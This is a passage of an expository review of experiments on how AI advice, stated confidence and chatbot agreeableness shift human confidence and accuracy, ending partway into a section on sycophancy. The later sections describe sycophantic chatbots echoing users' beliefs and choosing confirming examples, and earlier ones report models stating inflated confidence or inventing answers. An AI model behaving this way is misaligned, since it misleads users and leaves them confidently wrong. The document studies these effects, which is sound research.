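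All the "miscalibrated" wrong advice was labelled high-confidence, and all the "calibrated" wrong advice was labelled low-confidence. The paper's index of automation bias, which compares how often people abandon a right answer for wrong advice with how often they keep the right answer, was about three times as high for the miscalibrated advice (0.46 against 0.14). The simplest explanation is that people follow confident advice and ignore hesitant advice, which helps when the labels are right and hurts when they are wrong. Everybody also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may have contributed.

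Participants rated high-confidence advice more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence label fitted the advice made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). If developers used ratings like these as a training reward, they would gain more approval by raising the displayed confidence than by correcting it.

The study does not directly measure overconfidence in the final decision, because Fregosi and colleagues recorded people's own confidence on a scale from "not at all" to "totally", and accuracy can't be subtracted from a rating on that scale.

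*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and Lee, 2024) manipulates calibration more cleanly. Its 252 participants identified whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Half the participants got no help in judging that confidence. The other half were told in advance whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and they learned whether each answer was right during ten practice tasks. Nobody received feedback in the thirty tasks that followed.

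| Participants | AI's average confidence | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| No help | 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| No help | 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |
| Told, with feedback in practice | 60% | 45% | 7.0 points |
| Told, with feedback in practice | 70% | 59% | 12.5 points |
| Told, with feedback in practice | 80% | 46% | 8.0 points |

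Without a warning, 64% of those who worked with the overconfident AI thought its confidence was about right, and only 26% noticed that it was too high. They followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong. With a warning, 74% noticed. But they then trusted both its confidence and its answers less, and rejected many correct answers, so the warning raised their accuracy by less than a percentage point.

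People using the overconfident version could have done much better. The AI was right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time on three sets of photographs of different difficulty. The well-matched version displayed about those figures, and the overconfident version displayed about ten points more on each set, so someone who knew this could have subtracted ten points and lost nothing. People evidently took the bias as a reason to distrust the AI instead of correcting for it, roughly as one might discount a colleague who boasts. In *Learning to Trust*, discussed earlier, people did learn to make such corrections, but they kept seeing whether the AI was right. Ten practice tasks may be too few to learn this.

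This study is a case of inheritance, in which users take on the AI's overconfidence. The groups differed in how overconfident the AI was, and people who did not notice the overconfidence relied on the AI more. The published measures cover reliance and accuracy but not how sure people were of their final answers, so it is unknown whether anyone ended up more overconfident than the AI.

### How self-confidence moves towards the AI's

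A well-calibrated AI can still make people overconfident if they apply its confidence to their own work. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 270 people who used eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The experiment had three phases of 40 predictions.

In the first phase, people worked alone and gave an answer and their confidence in it, from 51% to 100%. In the second, they worked with an AI that got 32 of the 40 predictions right with an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to perfectly calibrated overall. On each question, people gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's. In the third phase, they worked alone again. Their own accuracy averaged about 64% and did not change noticeably between phases.

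The researchers measured the gap between each person's average self-confidence and the AI's 80.4%. It shrank by 0.42 standard deviations from the first phase to the second. In the third phase it grew a little but was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than in the first. People gave their own confidence on each question before they saw the AI's, so they could not have copied it. If the AI caused the shift, it was through what they had seen on earlier questions.

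Half the participants learned after every question whether they had been right. For them, the shift in the second phase was smaller (0.32 standard deviations, against 0.53 for those without feedback), and by the third phase the researchers could no longer distinguish the gap between their confidence and the AI's from the gap at the start. Without feedback, the shift persisted with no clear sign of fading. This makes sense if people rely on the AI's confidence when they have no record of their own accuracy. Someone who keeps learning that she is right about two-thirds of the time has a reason not to become 80% confident.

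The AI's role made no detectable difference, whether it advised, shared the decision as an equal, or decided everything while the person watched. Some people who had started above 80% confidence became less confident, and some who had started below it became more confident. But in the second phase, 201 of the 270 people were already overconfident and less confident than the AI, so any move towards its confidence widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so lowering their confidence towards the AI's would have narrowed that gap.

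The AI's confidence suits some decisions better than others. Among the 90 people the AI advised, average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points for first answers and 3.0 points for final answers. But 88% of those final answers agreed with the AI, which was right 80% of the time, so confidence near 80% was probably about right. For a person of average accuracy answering without the AI, 80% confidence was about 16 points too high.

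Of the studies discussed so far, this is the best candidate for an effect of the interaction itself, because the model was nearly calibrated and had no overconfidence for people to adopt. The main weakness is that every participant worked with the AI in the second phase. No group made 120 predictions without it, so practice alone could have brought people's confidence closer together. The AI's average confidence was also the same for everyone. If some people had worked with an AI that averaged 65% and their own confidence had moved towards 65%, practice would be a much less likely explanation.

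Users can also take on the uncertainty a model displays. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varied how a language model's uncertainty was shown to people using it to make decisions. With no uncertainty shown, their confidence in their own final answers averaged 4.25 on a five-point scale. It fell to 4.09 when they saw one estimate for the whole output and to 3.96 when they saw uncertainty about particular relations within it. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made no significant difference. People were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but the size of that difference did not detectably depend on the display. The displays therefore seem to have lowered confidence whether the model was right or wrong, which helps people who are overconfident on average but does not help them identify which answers to doubt.

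### More accurate and more overconfident

*As Confidence Aligns* used a specialized classifier, while *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied language models. The second paper measured the models and the people on the same questions, so the test for an interaction effect can be applied properly.

Researchers generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions by chaining together facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, so that a model would have to reason to the answer instead of just recalling it. Five models answered and stated the probability that they were right. Their average confidence was between 86% and 95%, while accuracy ranged from 35% for GPT-3.5 (worse than guessing) to 73% for OpenAI's o1. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 22 points for o1, 23 for Llama 3.1, about 30 for GPT-4o, 33 for Llama 3.2 and 59 for GPT-3.5.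 On a subset of 2,000 questions, people were right 66% of the time and 70% confident, a gap of 4 points.

The second experiment's main analysis covers 1,161 people who each answered ten questions and could then revise their responses. Before revising, one group saw no new information, another saw the answer from a randomly chosen model (GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1), and a third saw both the model's answer and its stated confidence. The payment rule rewarded honest probabilities the most. The overconfidence column below is calculated from the other columns.

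| What people saw before revising | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | 3.3, 4.0 points |
| The model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 3.7, 8.7 points |
| The model's answer and confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 6.1, 14.6 points |

The models made people more accurate, but people's confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy. Showing them the model's confidence increased their overconfidence further without a significant gain in accuracy. Reconsidering an answer without the model's help had almost no effect, as the first row shows.

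On the same 2,000 questions, the three models were right about 70% of the time on average and about 92% confident, so they were overconfident by about 22 points. People who saw both a model's answer and its confidence ended up almost exactly as accurate as the models and overconfident by 14.6 points. Their final answers were more overconfident than their first ones but less overconfident than the models', because their confidence had moved only about two-thirds of the way to the models' confidence. People therefore took on part of the models' overconfidence, and the title's claim that models "amplify human bias" is true only in comparison with people working alone.

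The answer-only group is harder to explain by inheritance alone, since its members had no confidence figure to adopt. They may have overestimated the models' accuracy, as the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments did. They may also have counted agreement with the model as independent confirmation when both had made the same mistake. The averages cannot separate these explanations.

Much of the harm came from answers given with less than full confidence. When a model's stated confidence was between 80% and 90%, seeing its answer did not improve people's accuracy, but it raised their overconfidence by 13 to 16 points. This happened because a small drop in stated confidence meant a large drop in accuracy. According to the line that Sun and colleagues fitted, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time when its stated confidence was 100%, but only about 54% of the time when it was 90%, which is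 close to chance on a yes-or-no question. A user who knew the scale could have made good use of the drop from 100% to 90%, but 90% looked like strong support to anyone who didn't.

People who were less sure than average at the start gained the most accuracy and also the most overconfidence, while those who were surer than average barely changed. Sun and colleagues also argue that the gain in accuracy may not be worth having. If people commit more money or effort the surer they are, they can lose more from overcommitting than they gain from being right more often. This depends on the task, since overconfidence does no harm in a quiz where only right answers count.

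The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may state more sensible probabilities. There is also contrary evidence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models did better on computer-based biology tasks than those without, and were more confident throughout. Both groups were very overconfident. When they claimed to be 100% sure, those with access scored about 45% on average and those without about 35%. The paper concludes that access improved the match between confidence and performance. This was true at any given confidence level from about 40% upwards, but people with access also claimed high confidence more often, so their average overconfidence could have been lower, the same or higher.

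### When the user's confidence stops carrying information

Even an increase of a few points in average confidence can do a lot of damage if a person's doubts also disappear, because people and organizations use those doubts to decide when to rely on someone else.

Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 65 right. She is 90% sure when she is right and 60% sure when she is wrong. An AI is right 80% of the time, says it is 80% sure every time, and makes its mistakes independently of hers. A simple rule for combining their answers is to follow whoever is surer. When she is right, she is surer than the AI, so her answer stands. When she is wrong, the AI is surer, so its answer replaces hers and is right in 28 of those 35 cases. Together they get 93 right, compared with 65 for her alone and 80 for the AI alone.

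Now suppose that after working with AI for a while, she is 85% sure of every answer she gives. She is always more confident than the AI, so her answer is always the one used.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Her confidence when right (65 cases) | 90% | 85% |
| Her confidence when wrong (35 cases) | 60% | 85% |
| Her average confidence | 79.5% | 85% |
| Joint decisions that are right | 93 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
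| Average confidence in the joint decision | 86.5% | 85% |
| Overconfidence of the joint decision | −6.5 points | 20 points |

Her average confidence has risen by only 5.5 points, and confidence in the joint decision has fallen slightly. But the pair now gets 28 fewer answers right, so confidence in the joint decision, which used to be too low, is now much too high. An AI that stated 86% on every case would limit the damage, because the rule would then always choose the AI's answer and get 80 right, but it would still make no use of what the user knew. The AI was calibrated throughout and the user's accuracy never changed, but her discrimination fell from perfect to none.

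Real people's confidence is a much weaker signal of whether they are right. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, people were right 81% of the time when they claimed certainty and 54% of the time when they claimed even odds. Their confidence is still useful, particularly because people and models were unsure of different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between people's average confidence on a question and the models'. So when the user hesitates, the model's answer is about as good as usual, and the rule depends on that.

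*As Confidence Aligns* offers some evidence that the signal fades. In the first phase, people who were more accurate were also slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation was 0.06 while they worked with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, neither distinguishable from zero. But it was weak to begin with, and a rough check that treats the first and last phases as separate groups of people gives about a one-in-twelve chance of a fall this large by luck. The correlation also compares one person with another, which would matter to a manager choosing whose judgement to trust. The example above depends on whether one person's confidence varies between her own right and wrong answers, which the study did not report.

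In one of the experiment's conditions, the more confident party decided, as in the example. There, people with larger calibration errors made less accurate joint decisions with the AI (a correlation of −0.43). This correlation is weak evidence that aligning their confidence with the AI's made the decisions worse. Most participants were overconfident, and an overconfident person's calibration error grows automatically as her accuracy falls, so poor predictors would produce the same correlation even if nobody's confidence had moved.

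One precaution is to record the user's answer and confidence before she sees the model's, which stops her from copying the model's confidence on that question. Li and colleagues' participants did this in the second phase, however, and their confidence still moved. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, people who kept seeing stated confidence of around 90% were no surer of their first answers than the control group (68.5% against 68.1%), even though the paper's account of response times implies that they saw the model's reply to each question before starting the next. Sun and colleagues' ten questions may be too few for the drift to appear, since Li and colleagues used forty. People who work with these systems every day see far more than that, usually without anyone telling them which of their own first answers were right.

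## Why people overrate the work they do with AI

Even when nobody tells people whether they were right, they get some sense of it from doing the work. Someone solving a logic problem in her head notices when she has to read the question three times, when her first idea fails, or when two answers look equally good. These experiences are rough guides to accuracy, but they take no extra work and come before she commits to an answer. When a chatbot gives her a finished answer in seconds, she skips the effort and misses these signs that the answer might be wrong.

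### What effort tells people

*Harder Than You Think*, a paper on outside help in general, reports eight experiments with 2,440 people. They judged their own performance more accurately when help came after a delay or when they had to choose to receive it. This makes sense if people learn what they can do alone by trying. Someone who has stared at a crossword clue for a minute before seeing the answer knows that she hadn't worked it out. If the answer appears at once, she can easily believe that she was about to get it.

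Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that a fluent AI answer can arrive before people notice a conflict or feel unsure, which is what normally prompts them to think hard. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from handing over a defined task such as long division. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* adds that people then judge themselves by the quality of the output, which AI improves faster than it improves their understanding.

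If this explanation is right, doing a task with AI should give people little sense of how well they did it. Their confidence should also be a less reliable guide to which of their answers are right than it is for people working alone.

### Law school problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025; journal version 2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested how well people judge work they have done with ChatGPT. In the first study, 246 people worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They had to prompt ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once about each problem before answering. On average, they solved 12.98 problems but believed afterwards that they had solved 16.50, an overestimate of about three and a half. ChatGPT seems to have raised their scores by about the same amount, since an earlier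 sample of 3,543 people averaged 9.45 on the same problems without AI.

Doing the problems did not make participants more cautious. They expected to solve 15.96 on average, and afterwards thought they had solved slightly more. The AI models in the study by Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues also did not lower their estimates after a task, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

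The second study had its own control group and offered a 50-pence bonus for an accurate estimate. Of its 452 participants, 245 used ChatGPT.

| | Problems solved, of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 | 0.61 |
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 | 0.62 |

People working alone overestimated their scores just as much. Nor did their confidence separate right answers from wrong ones any better, which counts against the idea that ChatGPT had removed useful cues. (Perhaps the cues were never worth much on these problems, since 0.61 is not far above guessing.)

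The equal overestimates are still surprising. Moore and Healy showed that people usually overestimate less when a task is easier, and ChatGPT had in effect made this task easier, so the gap should have shrunk.

Fernandes and colleagues examined this with a statistical model of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of the least skilled people to overestimate themselves the most. If $\theta$ is a person's skill and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns skill into a probability,

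$$\text{share solved}=\Phi(\theta),\qquad \text{share she thinks she solved}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta+b}{\sigma}\right).$$

A positive $b$ raises everyone's estimate. A $\sigma$ above 1 pulls estimates towards 50%, so weak performers overestimate by more than strong ones. In the second study, $\sigma$ was 1.53 for people working alone and 1.13 for those with ChatGPT. The researchers could not distinguish 1.13 from 1, so they concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect had disappeared among those with ChatGPT.

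In the fitted model, someone who solves 31% of the problems thinks she solved about 56% if she works alone and 55% with ChatGPT. Someone who solves 69% thinks she solved 79% alone and 84% with ChatGPT. Low scorers therefore overestimated themselves about as much with ChatGPT as without it, but high scorers overestimated themselves more with it. A likely reason is that solving 69% alone takes a good reasoner, whereas ChatGPT solves about 68% by itself, so a high score with ChatGPT is weak evidence that the person can recognise a good argument. Fernandes and colleagues also suggest that AI may have made people equally skilled but equally unaware of how well they were doing.

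(The effect disappeared only in the fitted model. In the first study's raw averages, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Some of that difference is automatic, because people who score 16 out of 20 have little room to overestimate.)

### Overrating oneself or overrating ChatGPT

Participants in the first study also estimated how many problems ChatGPT would have solved without them. Their average estimate was 17.7, but ChatGPT solved an average of 13.65 over 100 runs. A few people must have entered impossible numbers, because the estimates are more spread out than a 20-point scale allows. Two of the four score groups show no sign of such entries, and their average estimates were 17.7 and 18.0. People therefore overrated ChatGPT by about four problems, enough to account for their whole overestimate of the joint work.

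People who used ChatGPT did not seem to mistake its ability for their own. They thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without it, which is too high for a typical person but lower than the 13.62 that people who worked alone thought they had solved. The two figures come from different studies, and the first is an imagined score while the second was estimated after attempting the problems. Even so, misplaced trust in ChatGPT explains these results more simply than an inflated view of oneself.

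Lost cues could explain why the misplaced trust lasted through twenty problems. Robin Welsch, one of the paper's authors, says in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* that people usually had just one exchange with ChatGPT per question. Of the participants, 59% reported relying heavily on it, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. But those who said they worked out an answer first and then checked it with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 5.5 problems, compared with 3.8 for those who relied on it heavily. If lost cues were the explanation, the heavy users should have overestimated more. This evidence is weak, because people chose their own approach and the paper's group averages don't quite match its overall average.

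In both studies, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2.

People who only need correct answers are still better off with ChatGPT, even if they overestimate how many they have. The misjudgement matters when they decide whether to check the answers, or when they later have to work without help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a field experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave 994 students AI tutoring based on GPT-4. Students with the plainer version did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on a later test without AI. Their practice results would have been a poor guide to what they had learned.

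### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

In the LSAT experiments, everyone had to choose an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that were unlikely to appear in online text so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers.

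In the first experiment, people without AI abstained on 36% of questions, while those who could consult the model abstained on 6%. The second used recorded answers from the model to avoid technical failures, and abstention fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. The third also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Half of them earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for abstaining.

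| | Abstained | Right, of all questions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, no AI | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| Unpaid, AI available | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| Paid, no AI | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| Paid, AI available | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

The paper's abstract reports that confidence "nearly doubled", but this is true only of the paid groups. In the unpaid groups, confidence rose from 30% to 76%, or to about two and a half times as high, and these are the figures in press reports. If the confidence scale is read as a probability, unpaid people without AI were overconfident by 2 percentage points and those with AI by 66.

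AI turned abstentions into bad guesses and also lowered the share of all questions that people got right, so some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Unpaid participants seem to have done little but copy the model. One of its 18 recorded answers called the turtle in *Momo* green, which the researchers accepted. Another described the football uniform as white with blue trim, from which a user might have typed the acceptable answer "white". Someone who copied every answer would therefore have got between 6% and 11% right. Unpaid groups with AI got between 7% and 11% right across the three experiments that reported accuracy.

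When paid, people consulted the model slightly less often and got more answers right. When participants in the fourth experiment were reminded of the stakes at every question, abstention rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would reduce the effect of payment on abstention, but they found no clear sign of that. People with AI still answered far too often. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI lost about 38 cents each over six questions, compared with 7 cents for those without it, although saying "I don't know" every time would have cost them nothing.

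In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Among unpaid participants, abstention fell from 35% to 1%, much the same as when people had to request advice. *Harder Than You Think* suggests that having to choose help improves people's judgement of their own performance, but here it made little difference to abstention, perhaps because unpaid participants who had the choice asked for advice on more than five of the six questions.

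### Has the threshold moved?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. Suppose a person answers only when her confidence exceeds 40%. AI advice could make her answer by raising her confidence from 30% to 76%. Or it could lower her threshold to 20%, so she answers even though her confidence is still 30%.

The reported averages cannot show that people's threshold for answering fell, because such a large rise in confidence would by itself stop most people from abstaining. Evidence of a lower threshold would be people with AI answering at confidence levels where people without it abstain, and the third experiment collected the ratings needed to check this. The difference matters in practice because users with inflated confidence need better information about the model, but someone whose threshold has fallen may know that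 she is unsure and answer anyway.

A model trained to guess can lead users to give an answer when they would otherwise have said "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues raise the possibility that users pick up the model's tendency to answer rather than abstain, as well as the answer itself.

### Sensible delegation and rigged questions

The researchers chose questions the model would get wrong, so the fall in accuracy is not evidence about AI in general. They agree, and say they only wanted to isolate the effect of having an answer available. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

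Their reply to a related objection is less convincing. They argue that the fall in abstention could not have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people could have known, and nobody told the participants that the questions were traps or which answers were wrong. Someone whose chatbot is right about three-quarters of the time might reasonably be 75% confident in its answer about an obscure film, and so have no reason to abstain. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites evidence that people rely on AI particularly where their own expertise is limited, which is usually the right policy.

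Shaw and Nave's first experiment is a better test, because its participants could check the advice by thinking. They attempted seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the 359 participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

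People consulted the model on slightly more than half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time, so they noticed some errors but not many. The 79.8% probably overstates how much they deferred to the model, because some people would have chosen the same tempting answer anyway. Accuracy is a cleaner comparison because it includes everyone, whether or not they consulted the model. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the model got 71.0% right on puzzles where it was accurate and 31.5% right where it was faulty.

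Access to the model also raised people's overall confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. If half the puzzles had faulty advice, average accuracy with the model was about 51%, only 5 or 6 points higher than without it. Overconfidence therefore grew from roughly 20 points to 26.

Comparing people who happened to get different numbers of faulty puzzles is more telling. Each extra faulty puzzle out of seven lowered a person's expected accuracy by about 5.6 points, but lowered their confidence by only an estimated 1.1 points. The researchers could not distinguish this drop in confidence from zero, and it was unlikely to exceed 2.9 points. People's confidence therefore fell little, if at all, as the advice got worse, even though they could have checked it, as we would expect if a ready answer stops people from monitoring their own performance.

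Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and can be the best policy when the system is more accurate than the person. Checking takes effort, and most chatbots do better than 50% on such puzzles. But a policy of not checking doesn't justify being 77% sure in this experiment, and a user who never checks can't find out when the policy has stopped working. In a later experiment, paying people for each right answer and telling them how they had done reduced the problem but did not remove it.

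### When more help lowers confidence

Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, found that people do not always become more overconfident when they hand over more of the work. Participants made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of help in remembering and judging information. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who worked without help. Handing over judgement made people overconfident, but handing over both memory and judgement made them underconfident.

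The people with the most help were not the most overconfident, although they should have been if AI simply removed the feeling of difficulty. One possible explanation is that people's confidence depends on how much they think they contributed. Someone who still remembers the symptoms herself may feel that the diagnosis is partly hers and trust it too much, while someone who did almost nothing may notice that she has no basis for an opinion and doubt a good answer. The paper's title fits this explanation, though the researchers would have to vary people's sense of contribution to confirm it. Whether or not it is right, underconfident users waste time rechecking good answers or throw them away.

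### Developers who felt faster than they were

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when AI was allowed.

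The developers were professionals doing real work, and METR had not chosen the tasks to make AI fail. Their experience barely changed their estimate, much as solving twenty problems barely changed the ChatGPT users' estimates. Developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody saw how long it would have taken the other way. Reading a model's code may also feel easier than writing code, and people may mistake that ease for speed, although the trial did not test this.

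The slowdown finding is out of date. METR's follow-up, reported in early 2026, suggested that developers had become faster with AI, but METR considered the estimate unreliable. Many developers kept tasks out of the experiment that they no longer wanted to do without AI. If AI helped most with those tasks, the follow-up understated the gain. Developers who now believe that AI saves them time may well be right, but the 2025 trial gives good reason to time their work before trusting their estimates of how much.

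## How an agreeable chatbot makes a belief feel confirmed

People often bring a chatbot a belief they already hold. An employee might write, "I'm starting to think my manager wants me gone." The chatbot replies that the signs she mentions, some short emails and a cancelled meeting, are consistent with that. She takes the reply as a second opinion and begins her next message, "Since my manager wants me gone". The chatbot then helps her plan without questioning the belief, which makes it feel more settled.

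An agreeable chatbot makes a belief feel confirmed through a feedback loop within a single conversation. The user's belief shapes the answer, the answer strengthens the belief, and the stronger belief shapes the next answer. The effect is strongest with sycophantic models, which training on human preferences tends to produce.

### What five agreements are worth

Agreement supports a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose a user gives her belief a 50% chance of being true, and assumes that the chatbot would agree 75% of the time if it were true and 25% of the time if it were false. Each agreement then triples the odds. After five agreements the odds are

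$$1\times 3^5 = 243 \text{ to } 1,$$

or about 99.6%. If the chatbot would have agreed anyway, its agreement is equally likely either way and the odds should not move. She should still be at 50%.

Real chatbots fall between these cases. One might agree automatically 60% of the time and otherwise answer on the merits, as she assumed. It would then agree 90% of the time when she is right and 70% when she is wrong, so each agreement should multiply her odds of being right by only 9/7.

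| Agreements so far | What the user believes | What she should believe if 60% of replies agree automatically | What she should believe if every reply does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 68% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 78% | 50% |

The chatbot in the middle case never disagrees automatically, so its disagreement still counts in full. One objection after five agreements should lower her confidence from 78% to 54%.

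Even with an honest chatbot, 99.6% would usually be too high, because five replies about the same few emails aren't independent evidence.

### Why the answer follows the user's belief

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much sycophancy occurs because models revise their answers in response to whatever information a prompt contains, and give too much weight to what the user asserts. Researchers usually describe sycophancy as an attempt to win the user's approval.

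The evidence comes from four recent models and multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. The researchers added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied its stated source. Models often followed the claim when it came from the user, but did so far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source. The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, and the user's false belief still influenced the answers about as strongly as before. If the models were only trying to please the user, hiding the answer from the user should have weakened that influence.

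Giving some weight to the user's opinion is sensible, since she may have information the model lacks. But an answer influenced by her opinion is not an independent check on it.

Models differ widely in how much they defer to the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues also tested a set of questions in which, half the time, the model's first answer had been wrong and the user suggested the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. Opus 5 also changed its answer much less often for a source described as trustworthy (27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5), so its resistance to users was partly a general tendency to keep its first answer. Agreement from Opus 5 is still much better evidence that the user is right than agreement from Sonnet 5, but a user who talks to only one of them has little way of knowing how much weight to give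 its agreement.

### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

A chatbot can also confirm a belief by choosing examples that fit it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes how such examples affect a user who reasons perfectly from them but wrongly assumes they are a fair sample of the world.

A coin favours either heads or tails and lands on that side 75% of the time. A user who doesn't know which side it favours makes a guess, then asks a chatbot for a toss. The chatbot invents a toss from a coin that favours the side she guessed, without using the real coin. Whichever side it reports, she ends up 75% sure that the coin favours that side. Across many such users, half end up favouring heads and half tails, so only half are right and they are overconfident by 25 percentage points. With more tosses, each user becomes almost certain, but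 still only half are right.

The general result covers any number of hypotheses. Let $p(h\mid d_0)$ be the user's belief in hypothesis $h$ after her first evidence $d_0$. She names a hypothesis $h^*$ with probability equal to her belief in it, and the chatbot sends her an example $d_1$ that it draws as if $h^*$ were true. Her average belief in $h$ afterwards is

$$\sum_{d_1}\underbrace{\frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}}_{\text{belief in }h\text{ after seeing }d_1}\times\underbrace{\sum_{h^*}p(d_1\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)}_{\text{chance of receiving }d_1}=p(h\mid d_0).$$

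The chance of receiving $d_1$ is the same sum as the denominator of her updated belief, so the two cancel when we average over the examples she might receive, leaving the belief she started with. Users get no closer to the truth on average, even though each one grows surer. A user who starts out 70% sure of something false therefore has about a 70% chance of ending up practically certain of it if the conversation goes on long enough. She can't tell from the examples that she is wrong, because they look exactly as they would if her guess were true.

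### The hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. People see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Most guess something too narrow, such as "numbers going up by two". In their version, the true rule was that all three numbers are even. An example like 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so it feels like confirmation even though it doesn't favour the guess over the true rule. An example like 2, 8, 14 would expose the mistake because it fits only the true rule.

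The 557 participants played three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each round they saw three numbers, gave their best guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. The chatbot's instructions differed between groups.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a fixed list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
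| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about examples (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate them enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The default chatbot's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the chatbot that deliberately fitted its examples to the user's guess. People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule as people who used the default chatbot.

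The default group's confidence rose by only 5.4 points, so nearly all of the 62-point difference between the default and random groups comes from the fall in the random group's confidence. That group's average confidence must have started at 57% or higher to fall that far, and since Batista and Griffiths assigned people to groups at random, the default group probably started at about the same level. Its members would then have finished above 60% confidence on average, when about 6% of them were right. Most of their overconfidence was already there after the first three numbers, and the default chatbot mostly left it unchanged.

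The role of sycophancy is less certain. The default model might have continued 2, 4, 6 with 8, 10, 12 even without seeing the user's guess, as a person might well do. The random list made the examples independent of the user's guess, but it also made them much more varied. A cleaner test would keep the default model and hide the user's guess from it. If people still failed to find the rule and stayed confident, the problem would be too little variety in the examples rather than agreement with the user.

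### A hundred rounds of agreement

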